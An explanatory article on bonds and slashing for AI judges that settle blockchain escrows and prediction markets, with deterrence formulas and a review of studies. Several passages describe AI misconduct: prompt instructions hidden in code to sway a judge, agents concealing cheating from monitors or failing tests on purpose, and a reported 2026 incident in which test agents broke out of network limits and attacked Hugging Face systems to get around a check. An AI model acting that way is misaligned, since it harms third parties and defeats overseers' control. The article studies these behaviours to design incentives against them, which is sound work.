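# Staking bonds and financial penalties for wrong AI verdicts

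## How a bonded verdict works

A bonded verdict is a decision backed by a deposit that is forfeited if the decision turns out to be wrong. In the schemes that concern AI, a model reads a contract, a news report or a file of evidence and answers a question. That answer is the verdict, and something depends on it, usually a payment. Because a model owns nothing, its operator, the person or firm that runs it, locks up money or tokens in advance as the bond, or stake. If a later check goes against the verdict, the operator loses part or all of the bond under a rule fixed beforehand. This is called slashing.

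Most such schemes run on blockchains, shared ledgers that many independent computers maintain. A blockchain can hold money and run small programs, called smart contracts, that pay it out according to set rules. A smart contract cannot access information outside the ledger, such as who won an election or whether a website works. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the usual remedy, an oracle, which is a service that reports facts about the outside world to a program that acts on them. An AI judge backed by a bond is one kind of oracle, used for questions that need interpretation as well as data.

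### A $10,000 escrow

A client hires a freelancer to build an online shop for $10,000. The client pays the money into escrow, where a smart contract holds it until someone decides whether the work meets the agreement. The freelancer delivers the shop, but the client refuses to pay because the checkout page fails on some phones and the agreement says the shop must work on all common devices. An AI judge has to decide who gets the $10,000.

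*Kleros* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2020) opens with nearly the same dispute, between a French entrepreneur and a programmer in Guatemala over a claim too small to justify a lawyer. Kleros, the online court described in the paper, sends the dispute to human jurors. EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026) reports that the payments company Circle plans to have AI jurors and human arbitrators hear disputes over AI agents' work and decide whether to release the payment.

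Before the model reads anything, the operator posts a bond, here an illustrative $5,000. The model then reviews the agreement, the shop and both sides' complaints, and gives a verdict that the freelancer should be paid.

The money does not move yet. First there is a challenge window, during which anyone may dispute the verdict by posting a bond of their own. If nobody does, the verdict becomes final, the freelancer collects $10,000, and the operator gets the bond back along with a fee. Engineers call this design optimistic because it accepts every verdict by default and checks only the disputed ones. This saves work, but a wrong verdict stands if nobody disputes it, so somebody has to be watching. In the escrow case, the losing side has a reason to watch because it has $10,000 at stake. Where no one has so direct an interest, a scheme may need spot checks. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues,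 2026), a design for checking the work of AI operators, lets anyone recruit a few randomly chosen nodes to repeat a past run, with no penalty attached to the result.

A client who objects to a verdict must also post a bond, which the client loses if the objection fails. If objecting were free, every loser would do it, and the operator's correct verdicts would go before a panel as often as the wrong ones. Kleros lets each contract that uses it set its own rules on fees and deposits. As one option, Lesaege and colleagues suggest that whoever appeals pay an extra deposit, which goes to the other side as compensation for lost time if the appeal fails. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a system in which a language model rules on evidence that participants submit. A disputer who overturns the model's ruling gets the stake back and a small reward from transaction fees, while one who fails loses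 the stake.

The dispute now goes to a larger panel. On GenLayer, a network whose judges are AI models, new judges join the original group, and the panel doubles with each further round until a majority agrees or no more judges are available, according to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*. Panel members have also posted bonds, and the vote is stake-weighted, meaning each member's vote counts in proportion to their bond. On Kleros, where the jurors are human, each juror submits a sealed vote and reveals it only after voting closes, so that jurors can't copy each other.

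If the panel sides with the client, the smart contract refunds the $10,000, takes the operator's $5,000 bond and returns the client's bond, often with a share of the operator's money as a reward. If the panel sides with the freelancer, the operator gets its bond back and the client forfeits theirs. Designs differ on where forfeited money goes. Alves and colleagues split it between the challenger and the judges who checked the verdict, and burn any remainder or pay it into a treasury.

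They also differ on whether a mistake can be undone. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for settling prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. The design pays the winners as soon as the panel has voted but keeps the voters' stakes locked for a further period. Anyone who thinks the vote was wrong can post a bond and take the case to a more trusted reviewer. That reviewer can slash the voters who backed the wrong outcome and use their stakes to compensate the people who lost out, but cannot reverse the payout. Under these rules the freelancer would keep the $10,000 even if the reviewer found the verdict wrong, and the client would recover it in full only if the slashed stakes added up to that much.

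An operator that judges forty escrows at the same time could post forty bonds, but capital is expensive, so it is tempted to use one deposit for all of them. Using a single deposit to back several services or verdicts at once is called restaking. If a $5,000 deposit backs forty verdicts on a total of $400,000 in escrow, the operator can still lose that deposit only once. Liu and colleagues therefore admit a batch of disputes to voting only after checking that no voter's stake has to cover more than its full amount across the whole batch.

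### Error and corruption

A wrong verdict can be faulty or compromised. It is faulty if the cause is honest error or lack of care, as when the model overlooks the clause about phones or the operator uses a weaker model to save money. It is compromised if the cause is bribery, a conflict of interest or a security breach. For example, the freelancer might have bribed the operator, or the operator might secretly own the freelancer's firm. The freelancer might also have hidden instructions to the model in the shop's code, in which case the operator is a victim too. Liu and colleagues make much the same distinction for prediction markets between benign errors (an answer filed too early, a technical failure, a good-faith misreading of the rules) and manipulation.

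A bribe stops being worthwhile when the expected loss exceeds the corruption gain, which is the most that anyone can earn by causing a wrong verdict. In the escrow case that gain appears to be $10,000, though outside bets could push it higher. Eigen Labs, the company behind EigenAI, concedes that no protocol can know all the ways an attacker might profit, and gives the example of a bet placed elsewhere on a token's fall. A bond also discourages carelessness, since it gives the operator a reason to pay for a better model or a second reading. Bigger penalties barely reduce honest error, because an operator who has already taken every sensible precaution can respond only by charging more or turning down hard cases.

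It would make sense to punish bribery and honest mistakes differently, as courts do with fraud and negligence. A smart contract cannot do this because it has only the verdict and the result of the later check, and neither shows the operator's motive. A bribed operator can always say that the model misread the agreement, and a language model will write a plausible defence of either side. Telling a bribe from a mistake takes bank records and witnesses. The same penalty therefore applies to both, and if the bond is large enough to make a $10,000 bribe unprofitable, an operator whose model made an honest mistake loses the same sum. GenLayer's documentation calls for slashing large enough to deter "malicious or negligent behavior" without being too harsh on honest mistakes, but it does not say what amount would satisfy both conditions.

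Ethereum, the blockchain on which many of these schemes run, can distinguish between offences and penalise them differently. Its validators, the computers that maintain the ledger, all hold deposits. According to eth2book's *Part 2*, a technical guide to the network, a validator that goes offline pays a mild penalty, while slashing, which includes expulsion, applies only to a few very specific misbehaviours. One of these is signing two conflicting versions of the record. The two signatures prove the offence, so the validator's motive doesn't need to be established.

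### What sets off the penalty

A trigger is the event that causes slashing. The three triggers in use or on offer are a failed re-run, a reversal by a higher body, and a vote against the majority. They differ widely in what they can establish.

A failed re-run is the most mechanical ground for taking a bond. In EigenAI, the operator publishes an encrypted record of the request and the model's output, with a signed receipt. If someone files a formal challenge, the protocol selects a committee by stake. Its members run the same model on the same input and compare the results byte by byte. The operator loses the bond unless at least two thirds of them find an exact match. Two runs of a language model normally produce different output because of tiny differences in rounding, which Alves and colleagues removed by fixing every detail of hardware and software. In their test, machines with the same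 type of graphics processor gave identical output in all 10,000 runs, but output from an older type never matched. Alves and colleagues also found that defective memory had caused mismatches during testing, and they now require error-correcting memory. An honest operator with the wrong processor or defective memory would have failed the check.

A match proves that the declared model gave this answer to this input, but not that the shop meets the agreement. If the model misreads the clause about phones, every honest re-run repeats the error and the wrong verdict passes. A verdict swayed by instructions hidden in the freelancer's code also passes, because those instructions are part of the input. Re-running the model is therefore a good way to catch an operator who swapped the model or edited its answer, but it can't catch a mistake of judgement. Allen and colleagues make a similar point about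 oracles in general, which can guarantee that a program fetched the weather report from a given site but not that it rained.

Review by a higher body tests whether the verdict was right, because someone decides the case again, but the result is only as reliable as that body. Liu and colleagues prove that manipulation is unprofitable in their scheme, but they assume that someone appeals every manipulated result in time and that the reviewer always slashes the right voters. With AI judges, the higher body may not be much more reliable than the first judge. *Evidence Markets* sends the dispute back to the same model, along with the model's earlier reasoning and the disputer's argument. A second look can catch a fact that the model missed, but it is less likely to catch a bias, and the paper itself calls the judge a "centralized point of failure". Two competent judges can also disagree about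 a borderline website, and an operator on the losing side pays as if it had made an error.

The penalty for voting against the majority goes back to SchellingCoin, a proposal by Ethereum's founder, Vitalik Buterin. Lesaege and colleagues illustrate it with the question of whether it rained in Paris this morning. All coin holders answer in secret. Those who voted with the majority gain 10% of their coins, and the others lose 10%. The hope is that strangers who cannot confer will each report the truth because they expect the others to do so. The proposal is named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who described how people can settle on the same choice without communicating. Kleros uses the same principle but adds appeals. Jurors who did not choose the option that wins the last appeal lose a deposit for each vote, set as a fixed fraction of the court's minimum stake. The jurors who did choose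 it share the money.

This trigger can establish only that a judge disagreed with the other judges. Liu and colleagues point out that where the vote is final, the winning vote defines the correct outcome, so the scheme has no independent way to find that the majority was wrong. If five of six operators with equal stakes run the same model and it misreads the phone clause, the sixth pays the penalty for reading it correctly. Eigen Labs calls the general danger "tyranny of the majority". Its drastic remedy is to let anyone who posts a large enough bond create a fork, a second version of the staking token in which the offending majority owns nothing. Users then decide which version they regard as the real one. Eigen Labs expects forks to be a last resort, and nobody would create one over a $10,000 website.

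Eigen Labs also sorts faults by who can recognise them. Some can be proved mathematically by anyone, some would be agreed on by all reasonable observers, some can be detected only by the victim, and some are matters of taste, such as the best restaurant in New York. Eigen Labs would slash only for the first two kinds. A wrong verdict on whether a checkout page works on a phone would probably qualify, but one on whether the shop looks "professional", a common term in freelance contracts, would not. EigenLayer, the company's restaking system, has a stricter rule for restaked deposits in ether, Ethereum's currency, and allows slashing only for faults that can be verified on the blockchain itself. That rule excludes most of what an AI judge might get wrong about the shop.

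### Why votes count by stake

A bonded panel weights votes by money because nobody on an open network knows who anyone else is. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can practically always pose as many. If nine honest operators have one vote each and accounts are free, an attacker can open ten accounts and outvote them. AI makes this even easier, since one operator can run any number of copies of a model and present each as a separate judge.

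When votes are weighted by stake, an attacker gains no influence by creating fake accounts. The nine operators have staked $2,000 each, or $18,000 in all, so an attacker who stakes another $2,000 holds a tenth of the vote, whether in one account or a thousand. To get a larger share, the attacker would have to stake more money.

Kleros gets the same protection by lottery. Each staked token works like a ticket, so a juror with twice the stake is twice as likely to be drawn. In an example from Lesaege and colleagues, six people stake 10,000 tokens in total, and the system draws five of those tokens. Three people have one token drawn and get one vote each, and a fourth has two drawn and gets two votes.

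Stake does not measure competence. An operator with ten times the capital does not have a model ten times as good, and Gitcoin's *Staking/Slashing* (2026) lists rule by the wealthy among the method's limitations. Douceur names the alternative, a trusted agency that certifies identities. A platform that admitted only known, licensed operators could give each of them one vote, though it might still require bonds.

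### From building sites to AI judges

Deposits against bad work are much older than this software. Builders have long had to post performance bonds, which pay the customer if they fail to finish the job, and in the United States the Miller Act of 1935 made these bonds compulsory on federal construction contracts above a set value. Blockchain projects began using deposits in the 2010s. In 2012, Peercoin became the first working currency to use proof of stake, which chooses record-keepers by how much of the currency they hold. Ethereum switched to proof of stake in September 2022, and its validators each deposit 32 ether, which they can lose.

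Meanwhile, the deposit had moved from record-keeping to questions of fact. Nethermind's *Kleros* dates the SchellingCoin proposal to 2014. Prediction markets such as Augur, and later the oracle service UMA, had token holders stake tokens on their votes about real events, and by 2020 Kleros was applying the method to contract disputes. The latest step replaces the human voters with language models, and most designs for this date from 2026. Each step has applied the bond to claims that are harder to verify. Anyone can see that a bridge is half-built or check that two signatures conflict, but whether an online shop is good enough is a matter of opinion in borderline cases, which is where disputes arise.

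Evidence is needed on whether the penalty deters wrong verdicts, whether it falls on the right party, and whether it drives out honest operators. To be deterred, an operator has to expect that someone will catch a wrong verdict, and has to stand to lose more than they would gain from a bribe or a cheaper model. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, a formal study of blockchain security, describes the ideal as a system that takes the attacker's resources and leaves those of honest participants untouched. In the escrow case, the bond might instead be taken from an operator whose model had a flaw that only its developer could have fixed, or from the one panel member who read the agreement correctly. Honest operators also tie up capital and lose some of it whenever their model makes a mistake, with no bribes to offset the loss, so a penalty high enough to deter corrupt operators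 may leave careful ones with no reason to take the work.

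## How large a bond must be to deter one operator

The $5,000 bond in the escrow example was arbitrary. The method for choosing a better figure comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. If the offence brings in Y, the chance of conviction is p, and the punishment is equivalent to losing f in money, an offender who is indifferent to risk expects to gain Y − pf. If honest alternatives pay nothing, the offence stops being worthwhile once pf exceeds Y.

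Only the product of p and f matters here, and a higher fine costs the state far less than more police, so Becker concluded that the cheapest policy against such offenders is to catch very few and fine them enormously. But he argued that offenders who like risk respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the penalty, and that juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high. A panel might likewise hesitate to take $40,000 from an operator over a faulty checkout page.

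Employers also depart from the simplest theory, which recommends minimal monitoring and large penalties, by spending heavily on watching their staff. In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Katz, Lang, Summers and colleagues thought the most plausible explanations were that the law restricts penalty clauses in contracts and that harsh punishment hurts morale. Morale matters less when the operator is a firm running a model, but the firm can take its machines elsewhere if the penalties look unfair.

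An AI judge's operator, like an enforcement official, can be corrupted. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed paying enforcers enough that dismissal would hurt, then recovering the extra cost through an entrance fee or a bond. The operator's bond serves the same purpose. An operator that earns more than its costs also loses future profits if the platform expels it after a bad verdict, so a platform that pays well can require a smaller bond.

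### Three conditions

An operator earns a fee w for each verdict. Checking a verdict carefully, for instance with a stronger model or a second reading, costs c. A careful operator errs at rate e and a careless one at the higher rate k. Someone catches a wrong verdict with probability p, and the operator then loses the whole bond S. We assume for now that nobody overturns a correct verdict and that the operator cares only about average returns.

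A careful operator expects to earn w − c − epS. One that skips the check expects w − kpS. Care pays if the extra slashing that carelessness brings, (k − e)pS, is at least the cost of checking:

S ≥ c / (p(k − e))

An operator that takes a bribe b has no need to check anything. It gives the wrong verdict for certain and expects w + b − pS. Refusing the bribe and working carefully pays at least as well if

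S ≥ (b + c) / (p(1 − e))

The operator must also be willing to take the job at all, which requires

w ≥ c + epS + the cost of locked capital

Suppose a careful check costs $5, careful operators err 5% of the time and careless ones 25%, and a later review catches half of all wrong verdicts. The bond must then be at least $5 / (0.5 × 0.20), or $50, to make the operator check carefully. If the freelancer offers $2,000 for a favourable verdict, the operator will refuse only if the bond is at least $2,005 / (0.5 × 0.95), or about $4,221, which is more than eighty times as large.

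The fee rises less steeply than the bond, but still by a lot. With a $50 bond, the operator needs a fee of $6.25: $5 for the check and $1.25 for the 2.5% chance of being wrong and caught. With a $4,221 bond, the same 2.5% chance costs $105.53 per verdict, so the fee must exceed about $110. Capital costs add little. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) puts the return on staked ether at 4.7% to 7.4% a year. At those rates, locking up $4,221 for two weeks costs $8 to $12.

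By the same formula, the $5,000 bond in the escrow example would stop bribes of up to $2,370. That is little protection when $10,000 depends on the verdict, because a dishonest freelancer could offer several times as much and still profit. To withstand a $10,000 bribe, the bond would have to be about $21,063, with a fee of $532, which is more than 5% of the escrow.

### Honest error as a tax

Most of that fee pays for honest mistakes. If the bond is just large enough to stop the bribe, the expected loss from honest error, epS, works out at

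e(b + c) / (1 − e)

At a 5% error rate, the careful operator needs about 5.3 cents for every dollar of bribe that the bond must deter, whether the platform catches half of all wrong verdicts or a tenth. Becker's trade of fewer checks for larger penalties therefore doesn't change this amount. It falls only if operators make fewer mistakes or if less money depends on each verdict.

All this assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct verdict. If they do so with probability f, p − f replaces p in both bond conditions, because a penalty deters only to the extent that it falls on wrong verdicts more often than right ones. The fee must also cover wrongful slashing, so it becomes c + (ep + (1 − e)f)S before capital costs. The table shows how the bond and fee change.

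| Case | Smallest bond | Lowest fee, before capital costs |
|---|---|---|
| Care only, no bribe | $50 | $6.25 |
| $2,000 bribe | $4,221 | $111 |
| $10,000 bribe | $21,063 | $532 |
| $2,000 bribe, careful operators err 10% of the time | $4,456 | $228 |
| $2,000 bribe, review catches 10% of wrong verdicts | $21,105 | $111 |
| $2,000 bribe, review also overturns 5% of correct verdicts | $4,690 | $345 |
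| $2,000 bribe, review catches 10% of wrong verdicts and overturns 5% of correct ones | $42,211 | $2,221 |

Unless the table gives another figure, careful operators err 5% of the time and review catches half of all wrong verdicts. In the last case, the fee is larger than the bribe. Whether a larger bond helps depends on why detection is low. If the platform checks few verdicts but checks them well, both detection and wrongful slashing are rare, and Becker's trade of larger penalties for less detection still works. If it checks every verdict badly, a larger bond mostly raises costs for honest operators.

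*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) presents a theoretical model of fines on AI systems that cheat at their tasks. When a task has no honest solution, the system can either cheat and conceal it or give up, and a monitor catches a tenth of the concealed cheating. If the monitor never flags honest work, the fine must be 8.7 times the reward to make giving up the better option for the system. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest work, the fine must be 17.4 times the reward. No fine is large enough if the monitor flags honest work as often as concealed cheating.

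False alarms also use up reviewers' time. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model a regulator that uses AI to watch a firm but has limited capacity for human review. They find that partial investment in AI monitoring can cause congestion instead of deterrence, and that the false-positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection. An online court whose panels have a backlog of frivolous disputes would face much the same problem.

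The 5% error rate is also an average over easy and hard cases, and bribery is much harder to deter in hard ones. Suppose the operator, after reading the file, thinks the client is 60% likely to be right. If it rules for the client, it has a 20% chance of losing the bond, because it has a 40% chance of being wrong and review catches half of all errors. If it takes a $2,000 bribe to rule for the freelancer, that chance is 30%. Taking the bribe adds only ten percentage points to the risk, so the bond would have to be $20,000 to make the operator refuse, and no bond would be large enough if the operator thought both sides equally likely to be right.

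### Ways of softening the penalty

An obvious remedy is to penalize mistakes lightly and corruption heavily. Stigler argued for graded penalties in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) because an offender who faces the same punishment for a small offence as for a large one might as well commit the large one. Restaking creates this problem. If one deposit backs forty escrows and a single wrong verdict forfeits all of it, an operator that has sold one verdict has no financial reason not to sell the other thirty-nine.

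Grading penalties by fault could save honest operators a lot of money. Suppose investigators can prove bribery in a quarter of the bribed verdicts that review overturns. The platform could then take $50 for an unexplained error and $15,900 for proven bribery, and the $2,000 bribe would still not be worth taking. An honest operator would need $35 to $51, made up of $6.25 plus $29 to $45 for locking up the larger bond for two weeks. Under the flat penalty it needs $118 to $123. However, the savings have to cover the cost of the investigators. If they could prove bribery in only one in a hundred of those overturned verdicts, the bond would have to be almost $400,000.

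Another option is to let the operator abstain. Suppose that nine cases in ten are easy, with a 1% error rate, and the tenth is hard, with a 41% error rate, so the average is still 5%. An operator that rules only on the easy cases needs a bond of $4,051 and a fee of about $26. The fee includes the cost of reading the cases it declines and is less than a quarter of the earlier fee. But somebody still has to decide the hard cases, and the cases that people dispute are likely to be hard. It is also unclear how much an operator should be paid for abstaining. An operator paid nothing may guess whenever the fee exceeds the expected penalty, while one paid the $5 cost of a check can collect it without reading the case.

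A third approach scales the penalty with the operator's stated confidence. Under a proper scoring rule, the operator minimises its expected loss by stating the true probability that its verdict will stand. Under one such rule, the operator loses a share of its bond equal to the square of its stated confidence if a review overturns the verdict, or the square of one minus that confidence if the verdict stands. An operator that states 95% loses about 90% of its bond if the verdict is overturned and 0.25% if it stands. For an operator that states 60%, the losses are 36% and 16%.

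Because review misses half of all errors, even this rule rewards operators for overstating their chance of being right. An operator that is 60% sure has only a 20% chance of being overturned, so it does best to state 80%. A bribed operator can also exploit the rule. It expects a 50% chance of being overturned, so it states 50% confidence and loses a quarter of its bond whether or not it is overturned. On a $4,221 bond that is $1,055, well below the $2,000 bribe. To stop the bribe, the platform would have to roughly double the bond to $8,886, and the honest operator's fee would double too, to $222. The platform could do better by releasing the money only on verdicts with at least 90% stated confidence and sending the rest to a panel. The bond would then be about $5,199 and the fee $132, which is still more than under the flat penalty.

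Scoring also goes wrong if the stated figure affects the chance of a check. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies this problem in language models that report which factors influenced their answers. If the chance of an audit rises in proportion to the figure reported, the best response is to understate it. When the audit chance was independent of the report, the best response was fully truthful, and a minimum audit rate of 10% recovered about 98% of the truthful reporting. The pattern was the same under three scoring rules. These are calculated best responses, and live models may behave differently. For bonded verdicts, the result supports some random spot checks, because challengers choose their targets and may well avoid verdicts that sound confident.

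Insurance would spread the cost of honest mistakes, which matters most to small operators that could not survive losing $4,221. Operators would still bear that cost on average, since a fair premium would be the same $105.53 per verdict. Insurance also weakens the deterrent. If a policy covers 80% of any slashing, a bribed operator's expected loss falls from about $2,111 to $422, and the bond has to be five times as large to compensate. A $50 deductible would preserve the incentive to take care but not the incentive to refuse a bribe. An insurer could refuse claims that arose from bribery, but it would have to prove the bribery. Insurers may still be useful because they can inspect an operator's work and raise its premium after a claim.

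### When a rare check is enough

The most developed recent theory of rare audits concerns AI agents in training. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) ask when random audits make an agent prefer authorised behaviour to misconduct that it can try to hide. The company training the agent writes the sanction into the training objective and can make the sanction as large as it likes. Nobody posts a money bond, and results that depend on unlimited sanctions apply only partly to bonds.

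Gans and Holden find that rare audits deter every type of agent if evidence of the violation survives attempts to conceal it, the agent can't learn before acting whether an audit is coming, and the sanction can exceed the loss of the task's reward. If an agent can erase the evidence for less than it gains from the violation, no sanction or audit rate will deter every type. The remaining options are to reduce the gain, for example by giving credit for stopping, or to make concealment harder.

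If concealment makes review catch bribed verdicts less often than honest errors, the bond must be at least (b + c) / (q − ep), where q is the chance of catching a bribed verdict. If q falls from 50% to 25% while review still catches honest errors as often as before, the bond in the example rises from $4,221 to $8,911 and the fee from $111 to $228. If q falls to 2.5%, no bond will deter the operator, because a bribed verdict is no more likely to be overturned than an honest one.

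In Gans and Holden's model, stronger audits reduce misconduct but also lead the remaining violators to conceal more, and their chance of being caught can fall. If a platform doubled its checks and then slashed fewer operators, it could not tell from that drop alone whether corruption had declined or had become harder to detect.

Secrecy about audits matters because an operator who knows which verdicts will be reviewed can avoid even a huge penalty. Suppose an operator can spend $500 to find out whether anyone will review its verdict, and takes a $2,000 bribe only if nobody will. If a review always exposes the bribe, this plan is profitable unless reviews cover at least 75% of verdicts, whatever the size of the bond. Gans and Holden prove a more general version of this result, in which the minimum audit rate does not fall as the sanction rises. A challenge window has the same weakness when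 the operator can guess who will object. For example, the operator may expect an objection from a client with a lawyer but not from one who has stopped answering messages.

Gans and Holden apply their model to an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke out of their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the agents had already obtained the answers they needed by unauthorised means, but they expected a check on how they had got them, so they kept attacking other systems to find a way around it. The worst sanction they expected was disqualification, which could take away no more than the credit for the task, and agents that believed they had already been disqualified had no credit left to lose. Since stopping earned nothing either, an unauthorised attempt never left them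 worse off than stopping.

A penalty that took only the operator's fee would be just as weak, since losing $111 would not deter anyone from taking $2,000. A bond raises the most an operator can lose, but there is still a limit. The threat of further slashing does not deter an operator that has already lost its deposit or never had enough money to post a large one.

### Operators of unknown ability and honesty

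The three conditions treat the operator's costs and error rate as known, but the operator knows far more about them than the platform does. The platform can learn something about them from whether an operator accepts the bond. With a $4,221 bond and a $60 fee, an operator with a 2% error rate expects to lose about $42 per verdict to slashing and still covers its costs. One with a 5% error rate expects to lose $106, more than the fee, so it declines the work. A large bond with a modest fee therefore keeps out less accurate operators without a test, provided they know their own error rates.

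*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies the wider problem of how to instruct and reward AI agents whose abilities and preferences are unknown. It starts from the premise that an agent can hide an ability, for example by failing a test on purpose, but can't fake one.

In the main example, a designer tests an agent and then limits what it may do, for instance by capping its spending. The agent is biased towards higher actions than the designer wants, and the designer would like a tighter cap on a more biased agent. The result depends on how bias varies with ability. If abler agents are less biased, the best cap rises with the test score, no agent gains by underperforming, and the designer does as well as if it had known each agent's ability and bias. If abler agents are more biased, the designer would like to restrict them more, but they can fail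 the test to get the looser cap. The best policy is then a single cap for everyone, so testing doesn't help the designer.

For a platform that assigns escrows, the cap could be the largest sum an operator may decide. An accuracy test would be a good basis for that limit if the most accurate operators were also the hardest to corrupt. They might be, because a good operator has more future business to lose. But a very capable operator might also be better at finding outside bets on its own verdicts. Bergemann and colleagues offer no data on which pattern holds and call their examples deliberately stylised.

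How much an incentive can achieve depends on what the designer can observe. A reward achieves nothing if it depends on neither the action nor the facts, and it achieves the ideal result if it can depend exactly on both. Bonded verdicts fall between these cases because the platform can read the verdict but relies on a fallible review to judge it. Changing the size of the bond, S, does not make that review more accurate.

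### A bond that shrinks

The analysis so far assumes one verdict and one bond, but real operators answer thousands of questions, and many schemes slash only part of the deposit each time. Shang, Yu and Chen show that under these conditions a bond that looks large enough can fail to deter cheating. Their model covers operators that secretly run a cheaper AI model than promised and lose a share of their stake when a re-run exposes the swap. The evidence applies to checking computations, where an audit can prove cheating, and not to judgements.

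In the escrow example, suppose an operator deposits $21,105 and loses 20% of its current deposit each time someone overturns a verdict. The first penalty is $4,221, just enough to deter a $2,000 bribe. It reduces the deposit to $16,884, so the next penalty is $3,377. The next freelancer still offers $2,000, and the operator now does better by accepting. An operator that anticipates this has a reason to take the first bribe as well, because every penalty makes later bribes more profitable.

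Shang and colleagues calculate how much larger the expected penalty must be to prevent this. If an audit catches a cheat with probability q, each detection takes a share a of the stake, and the operator has a chance δ of still being in business the next day, the expected first penalty must exceed the gain from cheating by a factor of at least

1 + δqa / (1 − δ)

With a 1% audit rate, a 20% slash and δ at 0.95, this comes to 1.038, an increase of about 4%. The increase must be larger for operators that expect to stay longer. The exit rates that Shang and colleagues report, 0.5% to 1.5% a day, imply a δ of about 0.985 to 0.995, above the range of 0.92 to 0.98 they use. With δ at 0.99, the increase is about 20%. With the escrow example's 50% detection rate and δ at 0.95, the expected penalty would have to be 2.9 times the gain.

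The paper's estimate for existing services is less convincing. It is that operators on EigenAI and two similar networks could raise their profits by 1.5% to 8% by cheating persistently. The formula assumes that the expected penalty only just equals the saving from using a cheaper model. Yet the paper puts stakes at 1,000 to 10,000 times the reward for a query. With a 1% audit rate and a 20% slash, even the smallest of those stakes makes the expected penalty twice the reward, while the saving is at most 0.4 times the reward. Persistent cheating would lose money on those numbers, so although the flaw in the one-round test is real, the paper does not show that it makes cheating profitable on these networks.

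Taking the whole stake at the first offence would close the gap, since the operator would have nothing left to continue with. In Shang and colleagues' simulations, every cheating strategy lost heavily under full slashing. But full slashing would also wipe out an honest operator whenever an audit went wrong, so they propose a penalty that depends on the operator's record. The basic slash is 20% of the stake, and suspicion can add up to another 30%. Clean audits reduce suspicion, and a detected cheat raises it to the maximum. Suspicious behaviour also brings more frequent audits. Part of the stake can still be slashed for 200 days after the operator asks to withdraw it, so the operator can't cheat and leave at once.

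In the escrow example, the higher rate would take $8,442 from the operator's remaining $16,884 at the second offence and $4,221 at the third. Both penalties are large enough to deter the operator from taking a $2,000 bribe. The fourth would be too small, so the operator would have to top up its deposit or leave. New operators start under some suspicion, because otherwise anyone with a bad record could escape it by registering again under another name. Honest newcomers therefore also face larger penalties until they have passed enough audits.

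The scheme would need changes before it could be applied to AI verdicts. Shang and colleagues treat a detected cheat as conclusive, so the level of suspicion in their formula never falls again, however many clean audits follow. That may be fair to an operator that swapped its model. But if a careful AI judge had a 5% error rate and half its errors were discovered, it would be overturned about once in forty verdicts, and after the first reversal it would pay the penalty meant for proven cheats. A fairer rule would compare the operator's record with the error rate expected of careful work, but an operator could then sell an occasional verdict and still keep its error count within the expected range.

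## What it costs to buy a stake-weighted vote

A briber can corrupt a panel by winning over only the members whose combined stake decides the vote. Whether the bribe is profitable depends on how the gain from corruption compares with what those members could lose in total. Liu and colleagues analyze this comparison for prediction markets. They model voters as stake owners who want to make money, so the result applies to AI operators as well as to people.

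### How much stake one verdict needs

Let α be the share of the voting stake that an attacker must control to decide the outcome, and let π be an upper limit on the corruption gain. If voters commit a total stake of W to the question, the attacker puts at least αW at risk. The attack cannot make a profit if αW is at least π, which means

W ≥ π / α

UMA settles disputes for Polymarket, a large prediction market, and requires an answer to win 65% of the vote. If a wrong answer is worth $650,000 to somebody, voters must stake a total of at least $650,000 / 0.65, or $1 million, so that buying 65% of the stake costs at least as much as the wrong answer is worth. For the $10,000 escrow and a simple majority, the minimum is $20,000.

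Raising the threshold reduces the stake that a verdict needs. At 65%, the escrow would need only $15,385 in stake. But anyone with more than 35% of the stake could then block a decision. If a deadlock returned the $10,000 to the client, the client might pay to cause one.

The stake often has to be larger than π/α, because the formula assumes that attackers always lose everything they voted with. If review caught only half of the corrupt votes, as in the example of the single operator, the required stake would rise from $1 million to $2 million. If the rules instead took only 15% of a guilty voter's stake, it would rise to about $6.7 million. W also includes only the stake that voters commit to this question, so token holders who don't vote on it add nothing to its security, however much they own.

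The corruption gain is harder to measure than the stake. Once the true outcome of a market is clear, shares in the losing outcome trade for almost nothing, so an attacker can buy them cheaply, swing the vote and redeem them at full value. Liu and colleagues therefore estimate this gain, π, from open interest, the total value of the positions still open in a market. By that measure, UMA's entire pool of staked tokens was too small to secure 24 of the disputed Polymarket questions in their data.

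### One deposit behind several verdicts

Restaking complicates the calculation because a voter can lose the same deposit only once. Liu and colleagues give the example of a voter with a stake of 1 who could back either of two markets that each need a stake of 3/5. Backing both would put a load of 6/5 on a deposit of 1. If the threshold is 100%, each market's corruption gain is also 3/5, so the voter could sell both verdicts for 6/5, lose the whole deposit and still make a profit of 1/5.

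To prevent this, the protocol divides each market's required stake, r = π/α, among the market's voters in proportion to the amount each committed. A voter's load is the sum of its portions across all the markets it backs, and this load may not exceed the voter's deposit.

A voter's load is smaller when other voters commit stake to the same market. Suppose two voters each have a stake of 1, and both markets again need 3/5. The first voter commits 0.6 to each market, and the second commits 1 to the second market only. The first voter carries the first market's whole requirement of 0.6, but only 0.6/1.6 of the second market's requirement, or 0.225. Its load is 0.825, less than its stake of 1, so the protocol accepts the arrangement even though the voter has committed 1.2 in all.

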